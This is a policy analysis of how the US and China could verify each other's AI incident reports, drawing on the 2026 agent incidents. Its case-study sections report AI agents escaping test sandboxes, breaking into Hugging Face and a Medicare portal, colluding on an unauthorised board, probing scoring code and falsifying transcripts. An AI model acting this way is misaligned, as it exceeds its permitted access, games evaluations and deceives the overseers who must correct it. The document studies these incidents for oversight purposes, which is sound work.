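# Verifying another state's AI incident reports when agents run on cloud infrastructure in third countries

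## What have the United States and China agreed to report, and what would checking a report mean?

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a line of communication for incidents involving artificial intelligence (AI), so that one government could warn the other when an AI system causes serious trouble. The press calls it a hotline, though "incident channel" is a plainer name. Much of the worry behind it concerns agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task over many steps by using software tools and networks. An agent can run outside the country whose company built it, because whoever deploys it can rent servers almost anywhere. If the trouble starts on servers in a third country, the government that ought to send the warning may hold few of the records that would show what happened, and the government that receives it may hold even fewer. Verification means checking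 such a report with evidence that the reporting state does not fully control. Researchers have written much more about related problems, such as tracing cyberattacks, inspecting nuclear sites and obtaining data held abroad, than about this one, so any answer has to rely partly on inference.

### Two texts for one agreement

The idea predates the September summit. When Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the two countries would establish a protocol on AI safety. He argued in CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026) that the United States could hold talks because it was "in the lead". SecurityWeek's *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says* (2026) reports that four months later he proposed a more specific measure, a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect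 national security.

The United States and China discussed AI incident reporting as part of a trade negotiation. Their economic teams met in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September, and the New York talks covered sharing information on AI risks and giving early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. In a statement in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, China's Commerce Ministry said that Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, the two countries' lead trade negotiators, are in charge of the resulting AI dialogue and that they had already held a first session.

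Each government then published its own account of what the leaders had agreed. The White House published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), on 25 September. Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reprints the fact sheet's passage on AI. China's cabinet, the State Council, published its account a day later. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both accounts.

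| | American text, 25 September | Chinese text, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| The dialogue | "the U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "the China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Its purpose | to exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | to exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

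The difference between "by" and "in" November probably doesn't matter, since the Commerce Ministry gave the end of November as the deadline. The term "SI" is odder. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and prefers "super intelligence", and the White House fact sheet claimed that both leaders had agreed to use his term, but the Chinese passage uses "AI" throughout. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far beyond human ability, so a very literal reader could argue that an ordinary agent breaking into a database is not an "SI incident". Neither government has publicly indicated that it reads the term that way, but a state could use the wording to justify not reporting an incident.

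A less obvious change matters more. The American proposal of September covered incidents that could affect national security, but both final passages omit that qualifier and put nothing in its place. The two governments agreed to establish a channel, but neither passage commits them to report incidents through it.

### What November added

Bessent described the channel again on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations, a New York non-profit. He said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that the two sides had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports more specifically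 that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models. The September passages lack both of these limits, "serious" and "its own models". However, the limits come from one side's speech, not from a text signed by both governments.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account relayed in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. The account also included a pledge of greater cooperation on AI. The United States had not yet published its own account when Bloomberg filed its report, which The Straits Times published as *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

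A day later, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had also agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This pledge concerns how each state will use AI and doesn't address when one state must tell the other that something has gone wrong. At a press conference the same day, Trump only suggested that the two countries could work together on safeguards, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

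It is unclear whether the promised November exchange took place. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports the Chinese Commerce Ministry's announcement that the Board of Trade had held its first meeting by video on 13 November. The Board, which negotiates tariffs, came out of the same series of summits. Coverage of the summit contains no similar announcement for the AI dialogue. Officials may have met without publicity, or the governments may count the leaders' conversation as the exchange, since Bessent had said beforehand that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. The next obvious occasion is the G20 summit in Miami in December. Press coverage up to the last week of November gives no sign that the channel is operating.

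That same week, on 16 November, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips. The new limits cover overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. A Chinese official who reported an incident at one of these data centres might therefore also reveal to Washington where a Chinese company had been renting chips.

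### What no published text settles

The first gap is that neither passage defines an "incident". In *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, an AFP report in The Straits Times, Stephen Wu, the founder of an investment fund, asked whether the text defines the term and whether a stolen model, an intrusion carried out with AI, or a market crash would count.

The threshold for reporting is just as unsettled, and experts gave VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, quite different views of it. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on incidents that gravely harm people or the economy, such as an AI system accidentally carrying out a cyberattack that disables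 a hospital. Earlier in 2026, an agent from the American company OpenAI got into an Australian government health data portal. If the portal had been Chinese, the intrusion would have met Triolo's threshold immediately, but it might not have met Chan's unless somebody was harmed.

Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, made a different distinction, between accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research and deliberate attacks that use AI. Both could do great damage. A government might well report an accident at one of its laboratories or an attack by criminals on its soil, but it is unlikely to report an attack that it ordered itself.

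The only public guide to timing is Bessent's word "prompt". Nobody has set a deadline in hours or days, or the moment from which to count it.

EconoTimes points out that public statements also don't specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Triolo suggested dedicated technical staff, perhaps in the existing AI safety institutes or in new regulatory bodies. The senior people currently attached to the dialogue are trade negotiators, who would need help from someone who can read server records.

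Neither government has published anything about a right to check. The two September passages contain no provision for follow-up questions, sharing evidence or sending inspectors, and one seems unlikely to appear soon. Chan told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", and Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thought that the limited September results might already be close to the most the relationship can bear. If they are right, any checking in the next few years would have to rely mainly on evidence that a state can get without the other's formal consent, or on what the other chooses to share.

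### Who is who when an agent causes an incident

Suppose an American company (the developer) trains a model, a program that turns an instruction into text, computer code or a next action. A freight firm in Brazil (the operator) builds an agent on the model to look up port fees around the world every night. The firm runs the agent on servers in Malaysia (the host state). It rents them from a cloud provider, a company that sells computing capacity by the hour. One night a Chinese port's website blocks the agent from a page. To finish its task, the agent tries a few common passwords, gets into the port's database and copies a batch of shipping records.

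Several machines will have kept a log, an automatic record of what a system or network did and when. The port's log should show the entry and the files copied. The cloud provider can probably tell which customer was renting the server at that hour, and the Brazilian firm, if it kept its records, has the original instruction and the agent's steps. If the agent sent its requests to the model over the internet, the developer may have a log of those too. That makes four sets of records in four countries, only two of which take part in the channel.

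By Bessent's description, the United States should send the warning because the model is American, even though the server is in Malaysia, the operator is Brazilian and the victim is Chinese. This is an advantage of tying the trigger to each country's models. A rule based on territory would make Malaysia responsible for the warning, although it is not part of the channel, and Washington and Beijing could both truthfully say that nothing had happened on their territory.

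However, this trigger makes a government answerable for events that its own companies may never see. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone can download a copy and run it privately. The developer then has no log of what the copy does, and its government has no one in the country to ask. It is also unclear what makes a model a country's own. If a Chinese company downloads an American model, trains it further and sells the result, either government could plausibly say that the other should report incidents involving it.

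### Telling, checking and tracing

Notification, verification and attribution are easy to confuse, but they need different evidence. Notification is one government telling another that an incident has occurred. Verification is checking the contents of that message, or the reason none was sent. Attribution is establishing which system, operator, developer or state an action came from.

Notification, attribution and verification can happen separately. In the invented case, Chinese investigators might trace the intrusion to a Malaysian server and then to the Brazilian firm without any notification from Washington. Or Washington might send an accurate notification that doesn't identify who was responsible. But the most important question in a crisis, whether a deliberate attack is underway, calls for all three. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*,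 imagined agents getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure and found it unclear how either government would "assure the other a deliberate attack was not underway". Such an assurance would be a notification, and whether it calmed the other government would depend on how much of it that government could check, especially who started the agent and what they told it to do.

Verifying a report consists of three tests. Suppose that nine days after the intrusion, the United States tells China that an agent built on an American model entered one port's database by accident, and that the operator has since shut the agent down.

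Beijing can check part of the report against the port's own log, which should show whether there was an entry and what the agent copied. The port has no records that would help show whether the entry was accidental or whether the agent was shut down. Checking those claims requires records in Brazil and Malaysia.

Checking a report also means asking whether anything is missing. The agent may have entered other databases the same night, which would make the message true but misleading. There may also be separate incidents that Washington has not reported at all. These are much harder to find because Beijing has no message to start from and must learn of them some other way.

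To judge whether the message came in time, Beijing would need to know when each party learned what, which is usually harder to establish than when the intrusion took place. Nine days is a long delay if the developer noticed the intrusion within the hour, but the message was quick if the American government heard of it only on the eighth day.

Of these tests, only accuracy can be judged without an agreed rule, because a statement about a port's database is true or false whatever the two governments have signed. Calling a report missing requires a definition and a threshold that show it was due, and calling it late requires a deadline. The channel is voluntary and the parties have not defined a duty to report, so Washington would have broken no published commitment if it had kept silent about the port. Beijing could resent the silence and trust later messages less, but it could not point to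 a breach.

Even a defined duty would bind only governments, and a government can report only what it knows. Triolo's first step was therefore for both countries to set up domestic systems that require their major AI companies to report serious incidents. Only then could the two governments usefully agree on when to tell each other. Without such systems, a government that sends no warning may be hiding an incident or may not know about it, and the other government couldn't tell which.

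## Why is it hard to tell whether a report is true and complete?

A false report gives the other government something to test. In the port case, Chinese investigators could compare it with the port's own log. Each added detail is one more thing to check, so a state that wants to mislead does better to send a short, vague message or none at all. Without a message, investigators would have to search a whole country's networks for traces of something that may never have happened. Finding nothing would prove little, because they couldn't search everywhere.

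### How much silence is worth

A government's silence is still some evidence that no incident happened, because an honest and well-informed government would have reported one. How strong that evidence is depends on how often the government learns of incidents and how often it reports those it learns of. The numbers below are invented and only illustrate the reasoning.

A month without a report can be weak evidence that no incident happened. Suppose Chinese analysts see a 30% chance that an agent built on an American model causes a reportable incident in a given month. They think the US government learns of half of these incidents, tells China about 60% of those, and never reports an incident that didn't happen. Over 1,000 such months, they would expect incidents in 300. The US government would learn of 150 and report 90, leaving 210 unreported. It would also report nothing in the 700 months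 without an incident. That makes 910 months without a report, 210 of which had an incident, so the chance of an incident in a month without a report is about 23%, compared with the analysts' initial estimate of 30%.

Suppose China can also detect incidents independently, would catch 80% of them, and has found nothing this month. It would miss a fifth of the 210 unreported incidents, or 42, so the chance of an unreported incident falls to 42 in 742, or about 6%. Nearly all of the combined reduction from the channel and detection comes from detection, which would lower the chance to 60 in 760, or about 8%, even without the channel.

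The 6% figure assumes that China is as likely to detect incidents that Washington hasn't reported as those Washington has reported. But China is probably less likely to detect the unreported ones, since an agent that covers its tracks well can escape both the developer's monitoring and the victim's. Analysts might not notice this, because they can estimate their detection rate only from incidents that eventually came to light. If they caught only 40% of unreported incidents, the chance that one had occurred in a month with no report and no detection would be about 15%.

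The same arithmetic is a reason to avoid quick accusations. Of the 210 unreported incidents, Washington never learned of 150 and hid 60. If China uncovered one of the 210 and alleged a cover-up, it would be wrong five times out of seven. Even a government that reported everything it learned would leave the chance at about 18% after a silent month, because it misses half of the incidents.

### Why a government may not know

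In the port case, each company that holds records may see no reason to call a government. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compares reporting systems in nine American industries and suggests that knowledge of AI incidents may be spread along the supply chain, much as knowledge of pesticide poisonings is spread among farm workers, doctors and laboratories. It therefore recommends collecting reports from several kinds of people.

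Aviation gives an idea of what a mature reporting system can achieve. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that the US aviation regulator's systems capture 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. If Washington learned of 91% of AI incidents and still passed on 60% of those, a month without reports would lower the chance in the example to about 16%. But AI incidents may be harder to notice than bird strikes, which can dent the aircraft and be felt by the crew. An agent that copies some files may leave only a few lines in a log that nobody reads.

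No US federal law or regulation specifically requires AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents, as Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*. Two bills, the AI Incident Reporting Act and the FRONTIER Act, have stalled in Congress. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leading AI companies signed in September, commits them to finding and fixing safety problems, but it doesn't require them to notify a regulator and sets no deadline. The administration's new Super Intelligence Force is working out how companies might report breaches, hacks and other AI incidents to the government, but it is not a regulator, so another body would have to make its recommendations binding.

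### What three American states require

In the absence of a federal duty, three states have written their own. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, all oblige developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident". A frontier model, in these laws, is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The three laws define a critical safety incident identically, as any of the following:

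- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A "catastrophic risk" comes true and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer in order to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

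A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do so by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft or murder without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

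A serious incident can fall outside this definition. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Days later, Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, concluded from the definition that OpenAI arguably had no legal duty to report the breach. The first three categories require actual harm on a scale or of a kind that the breach did not cause, so only the deception category could apply.

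For that category, Arnold and Llerena thought one condition was arguably met, since OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skill and not to provoke deception. It was less clear whether the agents deceived anyone. The agents may have been hiding what they did, or just using every available means to finish the task. Arnold and Llerena found the last condition the hardest to satisfy, because a break-in with limited financial damage and no injuries falls far short of mass death or a billion-dollar loss.

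However, a regulator might well accept the agents' behavior as a sign of increased risk, because the three laws name unsupervised cyberattacks and evasion of the developer's control as routes to catastrophe, and the agents did both on a small scale. A company that preferred to stay quiet would still have a reasonable legal case for doing so. The invented port intrusion would be even easier to leave out, since it hurt nobody and the agent never tried to deceive its developer. Arnold and Llerena object to the whole approach because a developer often can't establish deception or increased risk until somebody has investigated, and a report is largely meant to prompt that investigation.

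When a developer does have to report, the rules differ mainly in speed:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining, or having good reason to believe, that one occurred | 72 hours after having good reason to believe that one occurred |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
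| Usual recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General |

California's law is already in force. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the legal briefing *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the legislative tracker BillTrack50 lists the same date for the Illinois law.

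All of these deadlines start when the developer learns of an incident. If the incident involves a downloaded copy of a model, the developer may never learn of it, and then no deadline starts. The laws let members of the public submit reports, but they don't require the operator or the cloud provider, as such, to report incidents.

Even a report filed on time might not reach the federal government. State officials may pass reports on, but they don't have to, and the California Legislature told them to "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security before they do. The report only has to give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a short plain description, though the states' reporting forms also include a question about whether the developer was using the model internally. It doesn't have to name the operator, give the servers' location or include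 any logs. If the Chinese government asked who had started the agent and what they had told it to do, federal officials couldn't answer from the form.

*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a stricter federal system. Before releasing a model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model poses no unacceptable threat. Any later event that weakened a claim in that argument would count as an incident, and the developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it. Omissions would be easier to identify because the developer would have written down its claims before the incident. However, the proposal covers only publicly released systems. One of the two models behind the Hugging Face breach was unreleased, so the proposal would not have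 covered an incident involving only that model.

### What Chinese developers must report

China has had a national reporting duty for longer, but it was not written with agents in mind. An August 2023 regulation requires companies that offer generative AI services to report "illegal content" to the government and give users a way to report problems, according to Wei and Heim. The rule clearly covers a chatbot that produces banned text, but it probably doesn't cover an agent that guesses a password on a foreign server, because an intrusion is unlikely to count as content.

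The Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator, recently added requirements. Lee and Hedlin list controls on how models behave, ways of tracing models, security testing, and safeguards against vulnerabilities and loss of control. They don't mention a duty to report incidents, but that is weak evidence that none exists. China also has general rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents, which appear to require reports within hours. But a duty on the owner of a hacked network would not necessarily apply to the developer of the agent that hacked it, particularly if the network was abroad.

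Lee and Hedlin judge that leading AI companies in both countries currently fail to supply the information the channel would need. China's difficulty is mainly that its government, despite having broad authority over technology companies, has split AI oversight among the internet regulator, several ministries and the state planning agency. Many of the people with the most technical experience work in private research institutes, which have no authority to demand access to a company's most advanced models or to inspect its internal records.

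The United States has a similar problem. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre has the most expertise in evaluating advanced models, but its access depends on voluntary agreements with the companies. Lee and Hedlin put its annual budget at $15 million, against almost $90 million for its British counterpart. In both countries, the power to demand records of an incident and the expertise to understand them often belong to different officials, which the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls the "expertise-authority gap". So a government may pass on a company's account in good faith without being able to tell whether it is right.

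### Reasons to stay silent and reasons to speak

Companies have reasons to keep incidents from their own governments. A report can bring lawsuits, bad publicity and scrutiny from regulators, while the penalties for not reporting are small. California's law applies to developers with annual revenues above $500 million, and its maximum fine for failing to report is $1 million per violation, less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. New York's fines can reach $3 million for repeat violations. Arnold and Llerena note that a company that volunteers information attracts more scrutiny than one that offers none. Higher fines would not necessarily encourage voluntary reporting, because companies will send fewer reports if they expect the agency receiving them to punish them for the contents. Wei and Heim therefore suggest separate systems for learning from incidents and for holding companies responsible.

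The Frontier Model Forum, through which leading developers exchange information about threats and weaknesses, has no part in mandatory reporting. In *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides published by the US standards agency NIST, the Forum warns against designing such exchanges so that they accidentally trigger reporting duties. That concern is fair, since companies might stop sharing information if doing so created a duty to report. But keeping the exchanges separate from mandatory reporting also means that several developers could know of a dangerous weakness before any government does.

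A government that knows of an incident faces a similar choice with higher stakes. Admitting the incident could lead to sanctions or demands for compensation. It would be embarrassing, particularly for a government that claims to lead the world in AI, and it might show a rival that a leading laboratory can't contain its systems. In China's case, it could also draw attention to the overseas data centres that the November chip rules cover.

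A state's main reason to report an incident is fear of what the other state might do if it discovered the incident itself. A government that finds a foreign AI agent inside a power company's network may assume an attack and retaliate, perhaps within hours. A warning sent before the discovery is more believable than an explanation sent afterwards, because the sender had not yet been caught.

A government can weigh these motives roughly by comparing the trouble it expects from reporting with the trouble it expects from staying silent. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that admitting an incident causes 1 unit of trouble, while having the other side discover it first causes 4. If the chance of discovery is 10%, the expected trouble from silence is 0.4 units, which is less than from admission. If the chance is 50%, it rises to 2 units, and the government does better to report. With these numbers,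 reporting becomes the better choice once the chance of discovery passes 25%.

So better detection would catch more incidents directly and also push the other government to report more of what it knows. But by the same logic, a government has the most reason to hide incidents it thinks nobody else will notice. This is another reason to doubt the 6% figure, which is based on the assumption that China would detect hidden incidents as often as reported ones.

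The wish to avoid retaliation can also produce false reports. A government whose agent caused an intrusion by accident would tell the other side so, and a government whose intelligence service sent the agent on purpose would probably also call it an accident. Suppose Chinese analysts believe that one such intrusion in ten is deliberate. If guilty and innocent governments would both send the same report, the analysts' estimate should still be one in ten after they read it. Only evidence that a guilty government would find hard to produce, such as records it couldn't easily forge, could change that estimate.

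### Why proof can cost too much

A reporting government is often most reluctant to share the evidence that would convince a sceptical one. To show that the port intrusion was an accident, Washington would want to produce the operator's original instruction, the agent's record of its steps, and an explanation of how it got in. If the agent had guessed a weak password, Washington would lose little by saying so. But the agents in the Hugging Face breach exploited a previously unknown software flaw. If a government sent a full account of such a flaw before anyone had repaired it, the recipient could use it to break into other systems with the same software. The government could wait for the repair, but then the warning might come too late to calm anybody.

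The record of an agent's steps is also sensitive because it can show how capable the model is at hacking, which safeguards were running and how the agent got past them. American officials already worry that Chinese companies train their own models on the outputs of American ones, and a long, detailed record of a strong model at work would be useful for that. The Asia Society expects AI-enabled hacking to be an especially sensitive subject in talks between the two governments, partly because of this copying and Chinese operations against American infrastructure.

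Some of these secrets belong to the state rather than a company. In June 2026 an American executive order set up a process for testing advanced models' skill at cyber operations. According to the Asia Society, the benchmark is classified because officials fear that publishing the capability thresholds could reveal something about how the United States attacks and defends networks. If Beijing asked whether the model in an incident was above or below the threshold, an honest answer would disclose some of the information the classification protects.

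Even inside one country, outsiders get limited access. From 2028, the Illinois law will require large developers to hire independent auditors, who can see everything reasonably necessary for their work, but the developer can make them read documents on its premises and restrict note-taking and copying. American companies would probably not give Chinese officials more freedom than they give American auditors, and Chinese companies would presumably be just as careful with American officials.

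Even full access might not show whether a report is true and complete. Ortega wanted a government agency to have extensive access to a model after an incident, including to some of its internal workings, but noted in 2025 that researchers couldn't yet reliably explain why a system had produced a given output. The operator's instruction is probably better evidence of intent, since it records what a person asked for, although a guilty operator could rewrite it. Some technical methods aim to prove one narrow fact, such as that a record has not changed, while keeping the rest private. They could reduce the conflict between verification and secrecy, but somebody would still have to choose which facts to prove, and a government with something to hide would choose ones that don't expose it.

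The government that receives a report also has secrets to protect. Suppose Washington reports one intrusion, but Beijing knows of three because its intelligence service has been reading a Malaysian company's network traffic. To show that the report is incomplete, Beijing would have to reveal what it saw and perhaps how it saw it, and the company could then cut off its access. Beijing might prefer to say nothing and trust the next report less. Washington would never learn that Beijing had noticed the omission. If Washington had left out the other two intrusions because it didn't know about them, it would have no chance to correct the mistake.

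## How did the AI agent incidents of 2026 come to light?

In 2026, agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google broke into other organisations' computer systems while being tested by their developers. These incidents provide some evidence of who notices an agent's intrusion, and how soon. The July breach of Hugging Face is the best documented case, because both the victim and the developer published detailed accounts.

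### How two companies found the same intrusion

OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, which measures how well an AI system can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI meant the agents to work without internet access. According to the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which OpenAI published in August, they got around this restriction on 8 July through a flaw in Artifactory, a program that supplied them with software packages. Between 11 and 13 July, they used leaked credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to take over some of its servers and copy private code.

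Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion. Its monitoring software, which uses a language model to separate serious warnings from routine ones, flagged it. The company cut off access on 13 July, about two days after the agents had entered its main systems, according to a chronology by the blogger Dubach. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company described more than 17,000 recorded actions and concluded that an autonomous agent had carried them out. It didn't know which model the agent used, or whether it was a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or one that anybody could download. It reported the break-in to law enforcement.

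OpenAI had seen warning signs much earlier. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed an agent using the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents scanning the internal network, and the staff on call decided that the test could continue. On 5 July, responders found that Artifactory had an unauthorised administrator. They rebuilt it, and the tests resumed on 7 July, a day before the agents got out again. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed some signs and failed to act on others. If an escape from a closed test counts as an incident in itself, OpenAI employees had seen one eight weeks before the company announced anything publicly.

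When Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion, OpenAI didn't realise that its own agents were involved. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later it received an alert about agents attacking its own cloud systems, but its investigators still had no sign of a link to Hugging Face.

OpenAI and Hugging Face found the link on 20 July by comparing records. OpenAI's investigators came across Hugging Face credentials in an outside storage account that the agents had used, and contacted Hugging Face so that it could cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them during its own response. It had also found the same storage account, and the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server, in its evidence. OpenAI announced the connection on 21 July. Hugging Face took about two days to respond to the intrusion,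 and the two companies took another week to identify the source.

OpenAI might well have found the connection without Hugging Face's announcement, since the credentials led it to make contact on 20 July. But its search began with the alert of 19 July, which new attacks inside OpenAI had triggered. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, there might have been no alert and no search.

OpenAI and Hugging Face are both American companies, and both had reasons to cooperate. On the day of OpenAI's announcement, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed there had been no malicious intent (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). Schneier (2026) argued in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* that the same intrusion by a Chinese company's model would have been an international crisis. An American victim and a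 Chinese developer would probably need much longer than a day to start exchanging stolen credentials and server names, if they did so at all.

### What each set of records could show

While fighting off the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from an outside machine the agents were using as a base. Schneier quotes the company's technical timeline, which reconstructs about 17,600 actions from these logs and matches them with records from Hugging Face's own servers. Together, the two sources let the company follow the attack closely, but the timeline still describes the attacker as one agent, whose aim was to steal the solutions to the test.

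Investigators with access to OpenAI's records gave a rather different account. Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR judged that the agents' main aim was to learn how the test's scoring program worked, not to steal the answers. Hugging Face has to repair the same damage either way, but in a dispute between governments, an attacker's aim could determine whether the victim retaliates.

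METR's access also had limits. OpenAI set the dates the investigation would cover and could remove non-public information from the published version, although METR reported no important removals beyond those it noted. OpenAI's own investigation was outside the scope. METR found gaps in the data it first received. OpenAI then invited the researchers back and gave them a fuller set, which still lacked a small fraction of the activity. The transcripts were so long that the researchers had to leave much of the reading to AI tools, which they described as often unreliable. The researchers also found that agents had falsified small parts of some transcripts. An invited investigator can therefore test a developer's account of one incident quite thoroughly but still be unable to tell whether there were others.

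The two companies' timelines also do not fully agree. According to Dubach's summary, Hugging Face dates the agents' first command with full control of the outside machine to 04:01 on 9 July. OpenAI dates the first code the agents ran there to 08:30, nearly four and a half hours later. OpenAI may lack the earliest commands, or the companies may be counting different events. Two cooperating firms can sort out such a discrepancy, but a suspicious government could take it for evidence of concealment.

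METR later called for independent investigations that also trace an agent's misbehaviour to its causes in training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that such investigations could take weeks or months, though narrower ones could establish the basic facts sooner. A government deciding whether it is under attack would need those basic facts first.

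### The Medicare portal

The Australian case took much longer to emerge because the victim didn't notice the intrusion. In an internal test, OpenAI had asked an agent to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another Australian agency, the agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from government papers released on 23 November, which place the break-in between 4 and 5 a.m. eastern Australian time on 19 June.

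OpenAI found the intrusion while reviewing billions of old test and training runs after the Hugging Face breach. Its security team had written up the case by 12 August, 54 days after the break-in. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, 29 days later, on 10 September. It attributed this delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later told a parliamentary inquiry that it is "better to inform, even with partial information", as The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports.

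Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) gives the usual figure for the total delay, 84 days. This counts from 18 June, the American date of the break-in, to 10 September, the Australian date of the email. Measured in a single time zone, the delay was just under 83 days. The extra day hardly matters here but would matter a great deal under a reporting deadline of 24 or 72 hours.

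The email went to a public inbox for security tips, and nobody at the agency read it for almost 36 hours. Staff confirmed the flaw on 15 September, told the Australian Signals Directorate (the country's digital intelligence agency) and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office heard on 19 September, nine days after the email, and the government told the public on 24 September. A staffed channel between governments could have saved most of those nine days, but it would not have shortened the 83 days before the email.

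Once Australian officials had OpenAI's email, they could check part of it. Services Australia searched its own logs for any agent activity that OpenAI had left out. Before the email, it had no particular reason to look for an AI agent in the logs of a little-used statistics site. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that Kwon agreed at the inquiry that the breach might have gone undiscovered without the email.

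The number of affected sites also changed. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that when the government announced the breach, it named three other sites the agent might have visited, and the deputy prime minister said those visits appeared normal. By the October hearing, the count had reached at least five government sites. A first report can therefore be incomplete even if nobody intends to mislead.

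Victims may also want to keep an incident quiet. On 18 September, the head of information security at Services Australia planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach unless both organisations agreed. He had a reasonable motive, since his staff were still repairing the portal. But if a developer and a victim agree to stay silent, a government that relies on public disclosures will not learn about the incident.

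### The cases at Anthropic and Google

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) adds that a malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems. The announcement came nine days after OpenAI's, so the Hugging Face case may have prompted Anthropic to review its own tests. The earliest breach was not public for at least three months.

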